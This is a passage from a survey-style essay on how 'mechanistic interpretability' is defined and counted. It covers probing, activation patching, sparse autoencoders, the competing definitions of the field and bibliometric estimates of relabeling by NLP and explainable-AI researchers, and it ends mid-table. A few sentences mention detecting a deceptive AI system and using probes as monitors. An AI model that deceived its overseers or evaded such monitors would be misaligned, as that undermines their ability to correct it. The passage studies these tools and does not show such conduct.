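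With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe was chosen on only 14 of the 113 tasks, and including such probes slightly lowered average performance. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by reducing the training data, unbalancing the classes, corrupting some labels or changing the kind of text between training and testing. The autoencoders gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. In one case, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English did not activate on the French translation.

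An earlier Anthropic report found a small advantage for autoencoder probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the report's baseline was too weak. When autoencoder probes and ordinary probes both used only the last word or word fragment of a text, the autoencoder probes won 2.2% of the time. They won 19.6% of the time when only they could use the whole text, and 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use it too.

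These results concern the use of sparse autoencoders to detect known properties. Sparse autoencoders are also used to find features that nobody thought to label, which ordinary probes can't do directly. Kantamneni and colleagues did find one feature that was better than logistic regression at spotting mislabeled sentences in a grammar dataset. Still, for detecting a known property, a new and heavily studied mechanistic tool did not improve on a technique that was nearly a decade old. Mechanistic researchers therefore have a practical reason, as well as a cultural one, to keep using ordinary probes.

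### What a keyword search would count

A search for "mechanistic" in titles and abstracts would find the probing paper by Tehenan and colleagues but miss those by Hewitt and Liang and by Elazar and colleagues. Such a search would show growth from almost nothing even if the number of probing papers published each year had stayed the same. *Unboxing the Black Box* uses probing as an example to explain why keyword searches miss relevant research.

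The size of the error depends on the search term and on which parts of a paper the search covers. Neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Kantamneni and colleagues use "mechanistic" in their titles or abstracts, but both discuss mechanistic interpretability in the main text. A full-text search would therefore find these two later papers, which a search of titles and abstracts would miss despite their clear ties to the field. A search for every word beginning with "mechanis" would also find *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, whose abstract describes probing as a way to identify a "mechanism".

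Sorting papers by content avoids the keyword problem but needs a rule for mixed studies. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on the syntactic abilities of language models and sorts them into behavioral, probing and mechanistic studies. It counts a paper as mechanistic if the paper investigates the model's internal dynamics, even if the paper also uses probes. Probing was one of the two most common techniques among the 140 papers in that category.

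In the same review, the number of probing studies of models like BERT, which read text in both directions, fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. Graichen and colleagues suggest that growing awareness of probing's limitations caused the decline. But researchers were also turning to other kinds of language models, and under the sorting rule a probing study counts as mechanistic if it also analyzes the model's internal dynamics. Some of the apparent decline could therefore be probing research that moved into the mechanistic category.

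## Activation patching and the search for a strict definition

Probing counts as mechanistic only under looser definitions of the term. Activation patching has met a strict definition from the start, because researchers use it to test whether part of a model's internals causes an output. NLP researchers were running such tests by 2020, under other names.

### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

In activation patching, a researcher saves some of a model's activations while it processes one input, then inserts them in the same place while it processes another. If the output changes, those activations influence it, which a probe's accuracy cannot establish.

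Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the method to find where a language model recalls facts. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before these reach the first layer. The model loses information about the subject, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
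3. In the patched run, the model receives the noisy input again, but the researchers restore the clean activations of one layer at one word. The later layers then compute as usual.

Two differences in the probability of "Seattle" summarize the result:

*total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)*

*indirect effect = P(patched) − P(corrupted)*

In an invented example, the probability is 80% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 45% in the patched run. The noise lowered the probability by 70 percentage points, and restoring one layer at one word recovered 35 of them. Repeating the patched run for every layer and word produces a map of which layers and words matter most.

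Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 factual statements with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The total effect averaged 18.6 points, and restoring layer 15 at the end of the subject's name recovered an average of 8.7 points. At that position, the model's feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, had a much larger effect than its attention heads (6.6 points versus 1.6). Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject, and that attention later carries the information to the end of the prompt.

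To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites the weights of one such layer so that, for example, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. On a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time. This shows that a middle layer can store a fact. It is weaker evidence about where the original fact was stored, since Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store it equally well.

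### Where the method came from

Meng and colleagues called their procedure causal tracing and credited the underlying idea to *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020). Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics. Suppose that a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin in response, and the aspirin also affects their disease. Mediation analysis can help separate the drug's direct effect on the disease from the effect that passes through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron or an attention head like the aspirin, as something that the input affects and that in turn affects the output.

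They studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", it gave "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, they kept the sentence about the nurse but set the neuron to the value it takes in the sentence about the man. They did the same with attention heads, using sentences with ambiguous pronouns. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them.

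Vig and colleagues used interventions because probes provide only correlational evidence. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) had the same concern, and in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* they used both probes and interventions on the same model. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers, but the reverse does not follow. A simple algorithm can solve such problems by determining how the two swapped words are related (flowers are a kind of plant) and reversing the relation if the sentence contains "not".

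Geiger and colleagues tested whether BERT works this way. They trained linear probes at 36 places in the model and could read the relation between the words at 34 of them. They then chose one promising place and swapped its activations between every pair of the 2,678 examples in their dataset, about 7 million swaps. If BERT uses the algorithm, a swap should reverse its answer when the two examples have opposite word relations and leave it unchanged otherwise.

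BERT behaved exactly like this within four groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. Geiger and colleagues report that random effects would almost never produce groups this large. But even the largest contains less than 4% of the dataset, so the interventions supported a much narrower claim than the probes had suggested. Larger groups may exist, because they tested only one place exhaustively and did not search every possible group.

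Saphra and Wiegreffe credit these two papers from 2020 with the first use of activation patching on neural networks. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, coauthored both Vig and colleagues' paper and Meng and colleagues' paper. None of the three papers uses "mechanistic" in its title or abstract, so a search for that word would miss all of them. A search for words beginning with "mechanis" would find two, because their abstracts mention "mechanisms".

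Activation patching soon came to be called mechanistic interpretability, but not all the papers that used it were. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Neel Nanda's 2022 guide classed the method as mechanistic interpretability and attributed it to Meng and colleagues, but put their paper in a different category. Saphra and Wiegreffe present this as evidence that technical distinctions between mechanistic and other research had become untenable.

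One could defend Nanda's choice. His glossary, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines the field as reverse-engineering networks "from the learned weights down to human-interpretable algorithms". Meng and colleagues located facts and edited them, but did not describe a full algorithm. If a paper's goal decides whether it belongs to the field, a paper can use a mechanistic tool without being mechanistic. However, this standard would also exclude many later patching studies that find an important component and stop there.

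### Four proposed boundaries

Researchers have defined mechanistic interpretability in at least four ways. Three examples show how much the choice of definition matters: a probing experiment without interventions, Meng and colleagues' patching study, and the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern.

#### A causal account of internals

The narrow technical sense of "mechanistic interpretability" requires causal evidence, so a probe alone does not qualify. Meng and colleagues' study qualifies because restoring the activations changes the model's answer. Research on induction heads also qualifies.

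#### A complete path from input to output

Some researchers in causal interpretability, including Geiger, want an explanation to cover every step between the input and the output. Meng and colleagues' account falls short of this because it covers where the model recalls facts about the Space Needle, but not how the model selects the city rather than, say, the building's height.

Saphra and Wiegreffe say induction heads are only one component of the path. A complete account of how a model continues "ABABA" would also have to explain how it recognizes a repeating two-letter pattern and how it predicts "B" after attending to the earlier letters. Nanda's guide, however, lists induction heads as an end-to-end circuit, in which one head records what came before each word and another uses this record to find and continue the repetition. The two sides agree on what the heads do but not on how much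 detail a complete explanation needs.

#### The four criteria of Ayonrinde and Jaburi

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the neural network itself, not the larger software system around it, which may include search tools or several models working together. Explaining a chatbot's answer by reading the reasoning it wrote beforehand would not qualify.

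An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give an example that fails this test, in which a pen falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether. The features in an explanation of a neural network must likewise be present in the model, not just a convenient way for people to think about it.

A causal-mechanistic explanation describes how one step leads to the next, without gaps. "Metals expand when heated" explains a rod's expansion by a general law. A causal-mechanistic explanation would say that heat makes the metal's atoms vibrate more strongly, which increases the average distance between them and so lengthens the rod. Correlations are not explanations of this kind, and neither are statements of purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood."

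Finally, an explanation is falsifiable if an experiment could show it to be wrong.

A probing result is about the model itself and is falsifiable, but it identifies no causal steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and researchers must be able to make the model mistake one case for another by inserting activations from elsewhere. A successful probe meets only the first condition. Deleting the information, as Elazar and colleagues did in 2020, tests the second, and patching can test the third.

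Meng and colleagues' study comes closer, since it concerns real layers and makes predictions that an editing experiment could have refuted. It probably still fails because its causal chain has gaps. The ban on gaps raises the same dispute about induction heads as the requirement of a complete path does.

#### Any use of internals

The loosest boundary is close to the broad technical sense, and all three results fall inside it.

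This sense is associated with "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability", a 2025 post by Nanda and others. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, researchers who take this approach choose tasks that stand in for a larger goal and judge a method by how well it performs on them. A probe that reliably detects dangerous requests would succeed by this standard even if nobody could explain how the model processes them. The approach differs greatly from the definition in the 2022 glossary, though Nanda wrote or cowrote both the glossary and the post.

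| Boundary | Probe without intervention | Meng and colleagues' patching study | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal account of internals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Complete path from input to output | No | No | Disputed |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four criteria | No | Probably not | Disputed |
| Any use of internals | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### "Ambitious" mechanistic interpretability

In July 2026, a writer on an AI safety forum warned newcomers that some terms in older texts had changed their meaning. "Mech interp" originally meant reverse-engineering models, which the writer said people now call "ambitious mech interp". The shorter name had come to cover any technique that looks at a model's internals to understand or predict its behavior. People used to call these "transparency techniques". The writer thought the change was reasonable.

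One commenter objected, asking whether people really use the term for things like linear probes, which have nothing to do with mechanisms, and calling this "perverse" if true. They conceded that they did not work in the field, and that an unambiguous term is better than one that sounds right, but still found the usage annoying. Someone replied that people do, and pointed to the posters at that year's mechanistic interpretability workshop. A single thread can't show how common the new usage is, but it does show that the original sense had acquired a separate name.

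### A strict or a loose term

The forum post also gives a practical reason for a strict term. Its example is an older text that says mechanistic interpretability would let people detect a deceptive AI system. The text was about models that researchers had reverse-engineered into understandable parts, but a reader who knows only the newer meaning could take that claim as a prediction about probes.

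Joshi and colleagues worry about a similar confusion in research papers. Saying that a circuit computes something, or that a feature controls a behavior, is a causal claim, which weaker evidence may not support. For instance, a probe may detect a property accurately even though pushing the activations in the direction it found does not reliably change the model's behavior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a strictly defined term makes it easier to say what a class of methods can achieve. They do not consider other kinds of interpretability worse, and accept that some may be more useful in practice, but think it is wise not to call different kinds by the same name.

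One argument for defining mechanistic interpretability loosely is that researchers have to inspect a model before they can reverse-engineer it, so a strict definition can separate the early steps of a project from the later ones. Another is that the strictest definitions, which require a complete path, exclude most early mechanistic research. Saphra and Wiegreffe note this exclusion and add that few researchers have adopted the requirement.

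Supporters of the pragmatic approach could add that a monitor can be useful whether or not it reveals a mechanism. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task is informative only if whatever produced it also matters outside the test. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoders, which failed when the kind of text changed. But this supports better tests as much as it supports a strict definition, and a paper can state the limits of its evidence under either definition.

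A strict definition would be better for measuring growth if people applied it consistently. The disagreement about induction heads, one of the field's best-known results, suggests they would not always do so.

### Comparing claims with evidence in 50 papers

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how closely the language of mechanistic interpretability papers matches their evidence. They took 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026 and rated each twice on a three-step scale adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

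| Level | Methods at this level | Words that signal a claim at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probes, inspecting attention | "correlates with", "predicts" |
| 2. Intervention | Activation patching, removing components | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Tests that a component is necessary or that a mechanism is the only one | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

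Each paper received two ratings, one for its method and one for the wording of its claim. A paper that used activation patching and claimed to have found "the circuit" for a task was rated level 2 for method and level 3 for claim, a gap of one. Patching can show that changing a component is enough to shift the output, but it does not rule out other components that could do the same, while the word "the" may imply that there are none.

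Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) used stronger language than the method supported. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. Gaps were most common in papers on finding circuits, where the average rate was 64%, and least common in applied papers, at 35%. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text, so lack of space does not explain the gaps.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made the main ratings with human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 with a fixed prompt, then rated the same claims. Their ratings agreed fairly well about methods (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well about the strength of claims (0.56, below the target of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance). The share of claims rated as having a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across models. Opus 4.5 found a gap in 42% of claims this time,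 compared with 53.5% in the main ratings.

The gap rate also depends on the coding rules. Joshi and colleagues gave "may encode" the same rating as "encodes", and they read "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists, although authors may only mean the one they found. When they reclassified gaps that rested only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47%. The rules also put "encodes" at the highest level, but a checklist for researchers at the end of the same paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. By the checklist's standard, a probing paper that says a model "encodes" grammar has no gap.

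Joshi and colleagues chose the papers to cover the main types of method, not at random, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. They also warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. The study measures how readers could interpret the wording, and some of the papers with gaps report results that other groups have replicated.

### How much a strict count would shrink

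The pilot study's ratings of methods are more useful than its gap rate for estimating the size of the field. In the main ratings, 150 of the 186 claims rested on interventions and 36 (19%) on observation alone. A definition of the field that requires causal evidence would exclude about a fifth of the claims in this sample.

The other ratings suggest a larger reduction. The seven models' average scores for methods ranged from 1.62 to 1.78. At least 22% of the claims must be at level 1 to produce an average of 1.78, and at least 38% to produce an average of 1.62. A plausible range is therefore a fifth to two-fifths of the claims.

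These are shares of claims, and the number of papers could shrink by a different amount. A paper that combines probes with patching would still qualify, so few papers would be lost if most observational claims come from such papers. More would be lost if the claims come from papers that make only one or two claims.

Nobody has published a comparable figure for the stricter boundaries, but they would probably remove far more. In the main ratings, none of the 186 claims had a method rated at level 3, which includes tests of whether a proposed mechanism fully explains a behavior. This suggests that few of the papers could demonstrate a complete path from input to output. The loosest boundary would remove nothing from this sample, because all 50 papers are about models' internals.

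A count that applies one of these definitions consistently must also include papers that never used the term "mechanistic interpretability". The causal definition would add the 2020 papers by Vig, Geiger, Elazar and their colleagues, and the loosest would add probing papers from as early as 2016. Either would raise the baseline, so growth since 2020 would probably look less steep than in a count of only the papers that use the term.

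## NLP interpretability researchers and their adoption of the term

NLP interpretability researchers wrote many of the early papers that a consistent definition of mechanistic interpretability would add to the count. They have had their own workshop since 2018 and their own conference track since 2020. If their research was already growing under its older name, some of the later growth in mechanistic interpretability papers could be a continuation of that growth.

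### Growth under the older name

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, counted the interpretability and analysis papers at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences. The number rose 78%, from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023. This was the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout those years, which excludes newer tracks such as the one for large language models.

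Authors choose a track, or subject area, when they submit a paper. Mosbach and colleagues collected these choices from program chairs, conference schedules and websites. Because the tracks' names had changed over the years, they merged them into 27 standard categories. They also trained a classifier to guess a paper's track from its title and abstract. They used it only for papers from outside the two conferences, so its errors don't affect the figures of 90 and 160. Papers count toward those figures whether or not their authors call them mechanistic.

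The track is much broader than the study of model internals. Mosbach and colleagues include any paper that aims to better understand the "behavior or inner workings" of language technology, so a paper that only tests how a model responds to misspelled questions could qualify. Of the 50 most-cited papers in the category, 32% had evaluation as a main contribution. The count also leaves out a lot of relevant research, including everything at BlackboxNLP, at the machine learning conferences and on blogs.

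The conferences were also growing. According to OpenAccept, a website that tracks acceptance rates, EMNLP accepted 752 papers for its main conference in 2020 and 1,047 in 2023, or 39% more. If ACL grew at the same rate, the interpretability track would have reached about 125 papers just by keeping pace with the conference. That growth would account for half of the track's 70 additional papers, and the other half would come from its share of the conference rising from 5.9% to about 7.5%.

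Even this modest rise is uncertain, because Mosbach and colleagues counted every paper in EMNLP 2023's "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" track as interpretability. Some of those papers may have been about building language models rather than understanding them. If 35 were, interpretability grew only as fast as the conferences did.

The starting figure has a similar problem. ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics* (2020) lists 29 accepted papers in the new interpretability track, or 3.7% of the conference's 779. If the total of 90 includes these 29, the other 61 came from EMNLP and made up 8.1% of its papers. The amount of interpretability research can hardly have doubled between two conferences in the same year. Perhaps many authors did not yet know about ACL's new track and submitted similar papers to older ones, such as machine learning for NLP.

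Track figures for the years after 2023 are scarce. Joanne (2025), in the forum post *ACL 2025 Opens Amid a Deepening Shift in Global NLP Research Participation*, puts the track's share at 6.4% but does not say whether this is a share of submitted or accepted papers. The conference's proceedings, *The 63rd Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (ACL, 2025), provide the totals needed to estimate the number of track papers in either case.

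| ACL main conference | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 779 | 1,699 | 2.2-fold |
| Interpretability papers, if the 6.4% refers to accepted papers | 29 | About 109 | 3.8-fold |
| All submissions | 3,429 | 8,360 | 2.4-fold |
| Interpretability submissions, if the 6.4% refers to submissions | 95 | About 535 | 5.6-fold |

On either reading, the track grew much faster than the conference, though the low starting figure for ACL 2020 exaggerates the difference.

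All this growth happened under the older name. ACL Rolling Review, the system that handles submissions to the main NLP conferences, still called the area "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP" in 2026, as ACL did in 2020. Counting papers by track therefore can't show whether the researchers have relabeled their work. The evidence has to come from what they write in their papers and say about each other.

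### The disputes of 2023

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers mostly shared their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the AI alignment community argued against publication because they feared the findings would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first conference papers presented as mechanistic interpretability to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023.

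A shift from blog posts to conference papers can raise a count of papers even if no one relabels their work, moves from another field or starts doing research for the first time. If the same researchers described one study in a blog post in 2022 and a similar one in a conference paper in 2023, and called both mechanistic interpretability, the count would include only the second.

As the newcomers began publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the new papers ignored earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov called one paper on reading and controlling models' representations important, but objected that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi recalled an example in a 2014 paper on word embeddings and thought the ability under discussion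 was probably "not new", although current language models probably had more of it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe collected these posts, and as members of the older community they may have noticed its complaints more than the replies. The posts are also weak evidence of relabeling, because people who reinvent probing are new to the field and have no earlier work of their own to rename. Their arrival increases the number of researchers, although the method they use is old.

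The organizers of BlackboxNLP tried to bring NLP and mechanistic interpretability researchers together. Belinkov, who described the workshop as the largest in NLP over the past several years, publicly asked mechanistic researchers to submit papers to NLP venues. The organizers invited some of them to a panel on mechanistic interpretability at the 2023 workshop, where participants discussed the divide. Neel Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers had begun to engage with general machine learning conferences but not with specialized NLP venues. ACL's preprint rules, which it has since relaxed, had been one deterrent.

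The outreach had little immediate effect. In their talk at BlackboxNLP in 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe said that mechanistic researchers still rarely attended the workshop or the ACL conferences. They also asked for a show of hands from people who identified with the NLP interpretability community, and then from those who identified with the mechanistic one. Their slides don't include the counts.

If few newcomers submitted to NLP venues in this period, a paper there with the mechanistic label probably came from an established NLP group or one of its new students. The label is much weaker evidence of which community a paper came from at the machine learning conferences, where both published.

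### Reasons to take up the name

Saphra and Wiegreffe call their section on the spread of the term "We are all mechanistic now". They give three partly joking reasons why NLP researchers would want to join in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

The first reason for adopting the term is recruitment. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed in 2024 that people who had not yet started a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. A professor can therefore expect more applicants by calling a project mechanistic than by calling it probing.

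Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources where they do the most good, had also given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Student societies at elite universities discussed the field and the risks of advanced AI over pizza. The mechanistic community had brought interpretability a level of attention that NLP researchers had seldom received. Before ACL created its interpretability track, many of them had struggled to find an audience.

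These incentives make relabeling plausible but don't show how much of it occurred. They could also lead to new research, as in nanotechnology. For example, a student might join a group because of the name and go on to trace circuits.

The newer vocabulary was spreading. In 2024 Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people in NLP about interpretability and analysis research. Their questionnaire listed mechanistic interpretability as an example of such research, alongside probing and several other topics. When they asked whether people used concepts from the field in their daily work, their examples included probing, induction heads and the "residual stream", a term from the Circuits team's work on transformers for the running total to which each layer adds its results. The researchers treated mechanistic interpretability as part of their own field, not as a rival to it or a name for all of it.

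### A survey with a new subtitle

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) changed the subtitle of their survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, between its first version and its publication. The survey covers the choice of mediator, the part of a network, such as a neuron or an attention head, through which an input affects the output. In August 2024 the subtitle was "A History, Survey, and Theoretical Grounding of Causal Interpretability". When the survey was published in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, the subtitle was "Surveying Mechanistic Interpretability for NLP Through the Lens of Causal Mediation Analysis".

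The authors had made the same substitution in the introduction, as a comparison with *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) shows.

| Part of the survey | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the historical section | "causal interpretability for neural networks" | "mechanistic interpretability for neural networks more broadly" |
| Where the history ends | "the current causal and mechanistic interpretability wave" | "the current wave of mechanistic interpretability research" |
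| Where the mediators come from | "causal interpretability studies" | "MI studies" |
| Subject of the abstract's first sentence | "neural networks" | "language models" |

The rest of the abstract hardly changed, and both versions propose organizing the field by type of mediator. Relabeling is a fair description of these passages.

But Mueller and colleagues do not treat the two names as synonyms. They define mechanistic interpretability as any study of a model's internal components that aims to understand, explain or modify its behavior, and causal interpretability as any study that intervenes on a model's inputs or representations. Sparse autoencoders meet only the first definition because they find correlations, and methods that change only the input meet only the second. The survey concentrates on causal studies of internals, which meet both definitions, so either name fits. The new name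 also reflects a narrower focus on language models, and reviewers may have suggested some of the changes.

In the published version, Mueller and colleagues also apply the name to earlier work. They suggest that the first mechanistic interpretability study was arguably the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, because its authors inspected the weights of a small network to find out what rules it had learned. Chris Olah coined the term 34 years later. They see the first hints of the current wave in intervention studies from 2017 and 2018, several of them by NLP researchers. People later credited nanotechnology with two Nobel Prizes in a similar way.

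Whether a search finds the survey depends on the search term and the field searched. A search for "mechanistic" in titles finds only the later version. The same search in abstracts finds both versions, because both mention "mechanistic understanding", but a search of abstracts for "mechanistic interpretability" finds neither. The keywords that Mueller and colleagues list on the journal's website include "Interpretability" and "Causal Mediation Analysis" but not "mechanistic".

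The survey's authors come from both communities. They include Belinkov but also Samuel Marks of Anthropic, so this is not simply a case of NLP researchers adopting the outsiders' term. A single survey also doesn't show how often researchers rename their work. Other surveys used the name from the start. For example, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), which appeared in an ACL publication, has "Actionable Mechanistic Interpretability" in its subtitle.

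### A change of methods as well as a name

NLP researchers could reply that they did more than rename their work, because many of them migrated from probing to interventions. The history by Mueller and colleagues, in which the weaknesses of probing studies encouraged researchers to look for causal methods, supports this. In one of the earliest examples, from 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe and then used it to change the model's activations.

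The timing weakens this reply, however. By this account, the shift to interventions began in 2017 or 2018 and became popular in 2020, when Olah's team introduced the term for its work on vision models. Most of the evidence that NLP researchers adopted the name dates from 2023 or later. Those who had been running interventions since 2020 therefore took up the name several years after they changed their methods.

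A study that checks authors' earlier publications would have to decide how far back to look, and its answer could depend heavily on that decision. Belinkov is an example. In 2017 Belinkov and colleagues probed translation models for morphology, the structure of words. In 2020 Belinkov coauthored the study that applied causal mediation analysis to gender bias in GPT-2, and later the survey with the new subtitle. The recent work looks like migration when compared with the 2017 work, because the methods differ, but it looks like relabeling when compared with the 2020 study, because it continues the same approach under another name.

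Some methods arrived in NLP along with the term "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the search for circuits has inspired NLP researchers, citing work from 2024. Sparse autoencoders may be another example, and BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 lists a benchmark for evaluating them among its 28 full papers. An NLP group that took up either method after years of probing has changed the substance of its research, although Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that NLP researchers had been interested in sparse representations since at least 2018.

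Influence also ran in the other direction, as mechanistic researchers adopted linear probes and returned to gradient-based attribution. Olah had wanted to distinguish the field from saliency maps, which come from that same family of methods. Some mechanistic researchers have also begun to use tools from linguistics. As the two sets of methods converge, it becomes harder to say which researchers have moved from one group to the other.

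Nobody has measured how much of the older community's work was relabeled. Saphra and Wiegreffe offer only a history with examples. A researcher could measure it by taking everyone who published in the interpretability track in 2020, following their papers through to 2026, and recording when each author first used the term "mechanistic" and when each first used interventions or circuits.

The track counts allow a rough estimate of how many papers the community could have contributed. EMNLP accepted 1,811 main-conference papers in 2025, according to ACL's *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025). If interpretability had the same 6.4% share there as at ACL, and if that share refers to accepted papers, the two conferences published about 225 interpretability papers that year. Findings, which publishes papers that narrowly miss the main conferences, would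 add about 180 more at the same share. Even if all of these papers had been called mechanistic interpretability, they would have added only about 400 to that year's count. That could account for most of a keyword count in the hundreds, but not one in the thousands, unless NLP researchers also published many such papers elsewhere.

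## Explainable AI and the journal databases

Explainable AI is a much larger field than NLP interpretability, so if even a small fraction of its researchers relabeled their work, the number of mechanistic interpretability papers could rise steeply. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's survey *Unboxing the Black Box* gives figures for both fields, based on searches of Scopus, Web of Science and PubMed in spring 2025.

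### Searching for a phrase

They put every search term in quotation marks, so the databases looked for the exact phrase. Web of Science returned these numbers of papers:

| Phrase | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Growth, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 | 7.7-fold |
| "explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 | 2.1-fold |

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka name two faults in such searches, "exclusion" and "broadness". Exclusion means the search misses relevant papers that never use the term, perhaps because their authors don't know it. The search also misses research that appeared only on blogs and forums, which the databases don't list. Broadness means the search finds papers about mechanisms in biology, medicine or physics. Most of the papers they found in PubMed were medical, including a study of glioblastoma, a brain cancer.

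Search terms that remove more false matches also tend to miss more relevant papers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that "mechanistic interpretability" alone was too broad, but that adding "neural networks" excluded too much. Their main search, in Scopus, combined "mechanistic interpretability" with "machine learning". This can't remove every false match, since the glioblastoma study also used machine learning. They report notable growth in Scopus since 2020 but give yearly numbers in the text only for Web of Science.

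The number of papers a search finds can depend more on its exact wording than on the subject. Searches for 2024 found 64 papers with the phrase "interpretable artificial intelligence" and 960 with "interpretable machine learning". The figures for explainable AI are probably too low, because the search would miss papers that use only "explainable AI" or "XAI".

Some of the figures for mechanistic interpretability are also hard to reconcile. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say that Web of Science listed 24 papers with the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" on April 17, 2025, but their figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to 35. They may have repeated the search on May 8, when they searched for explainable AI, but then the database would have had to add at least 11 older papers in three weeks. They may instead have used different search settings. They also report 23 papers for 2024 both for the phrase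 alone and for the phrase with "machine learning", which can be right only if all 23 papers mention machine learning.

With so few papers, small errors change the growth rate considerably. Two more papers in 2022 would have reduced the growth from 7.7-fold to 4.6-fold.

### How much relabeling the counts could hide

The number of papers on explainable AI rose by 36% in 2023 and by 54% in 2024, as the mechanistic label spread. These figures show no sign that researchers were relabeling explainable AI work as mechanistic interpretability on a large scale.

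But relabeling even a small share of explainable AI papers could greatly increase the number of mechanistic interpretability papers. If 1% of the explainable AI papers from 2024 had taken the mechanistic label, they would have added about 20 papers to the 23 that mechanistic interpretability had, nearly doubling the count.

The mechanistic count rose by 20 papers between 2022 and 2024. If all 20 were explainable AI papers under a new name, then without the relabeling explainable AI would have had 1,983 papers in 2024 instead of 1,963, and would have grown by 56% that year instead of 54%. That difference is too small to detect. Because the older field is 85 times as large, we can learn little about relabeling by looking for a decline in the older label.

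A newer count has a similar limitation. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found 100 mechanistic interpretability papers at three venues in 2025, a 3.7-fold rise, with "no analogous topic declining to compensate". A topic of similar size therefore probably didn't just change its name. But a much larger, growing topic could have supplied the about 73 additional papers without shrinking.

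### Explainability papers at machine learning conferences

At the main machine learning conferences, the two kinds of research are closer in size, so a shift between them would be easier to see. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined two editions each of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They selected papers whose abstracts contained words such as "explainable" or "interpretability", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to keep those that presented explainability as their main subject, which left 617 papers.

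The model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. One question was whether the paper was presented as primarily about mechanistic interpretability. Another was whether it was presented as primarily about feature attribution, a family of methods, including saliency maps, that score how much each part of an input mattered. A paper could count as both.

The percentages that Moshkovitz and colleagues report for each conference imply roughly these numbers:

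| | NeurIPS 2023, ICML 2023, ICLR 2024 | NeurIPS 2024, ICML 2024, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability papers | 244 | 370 |
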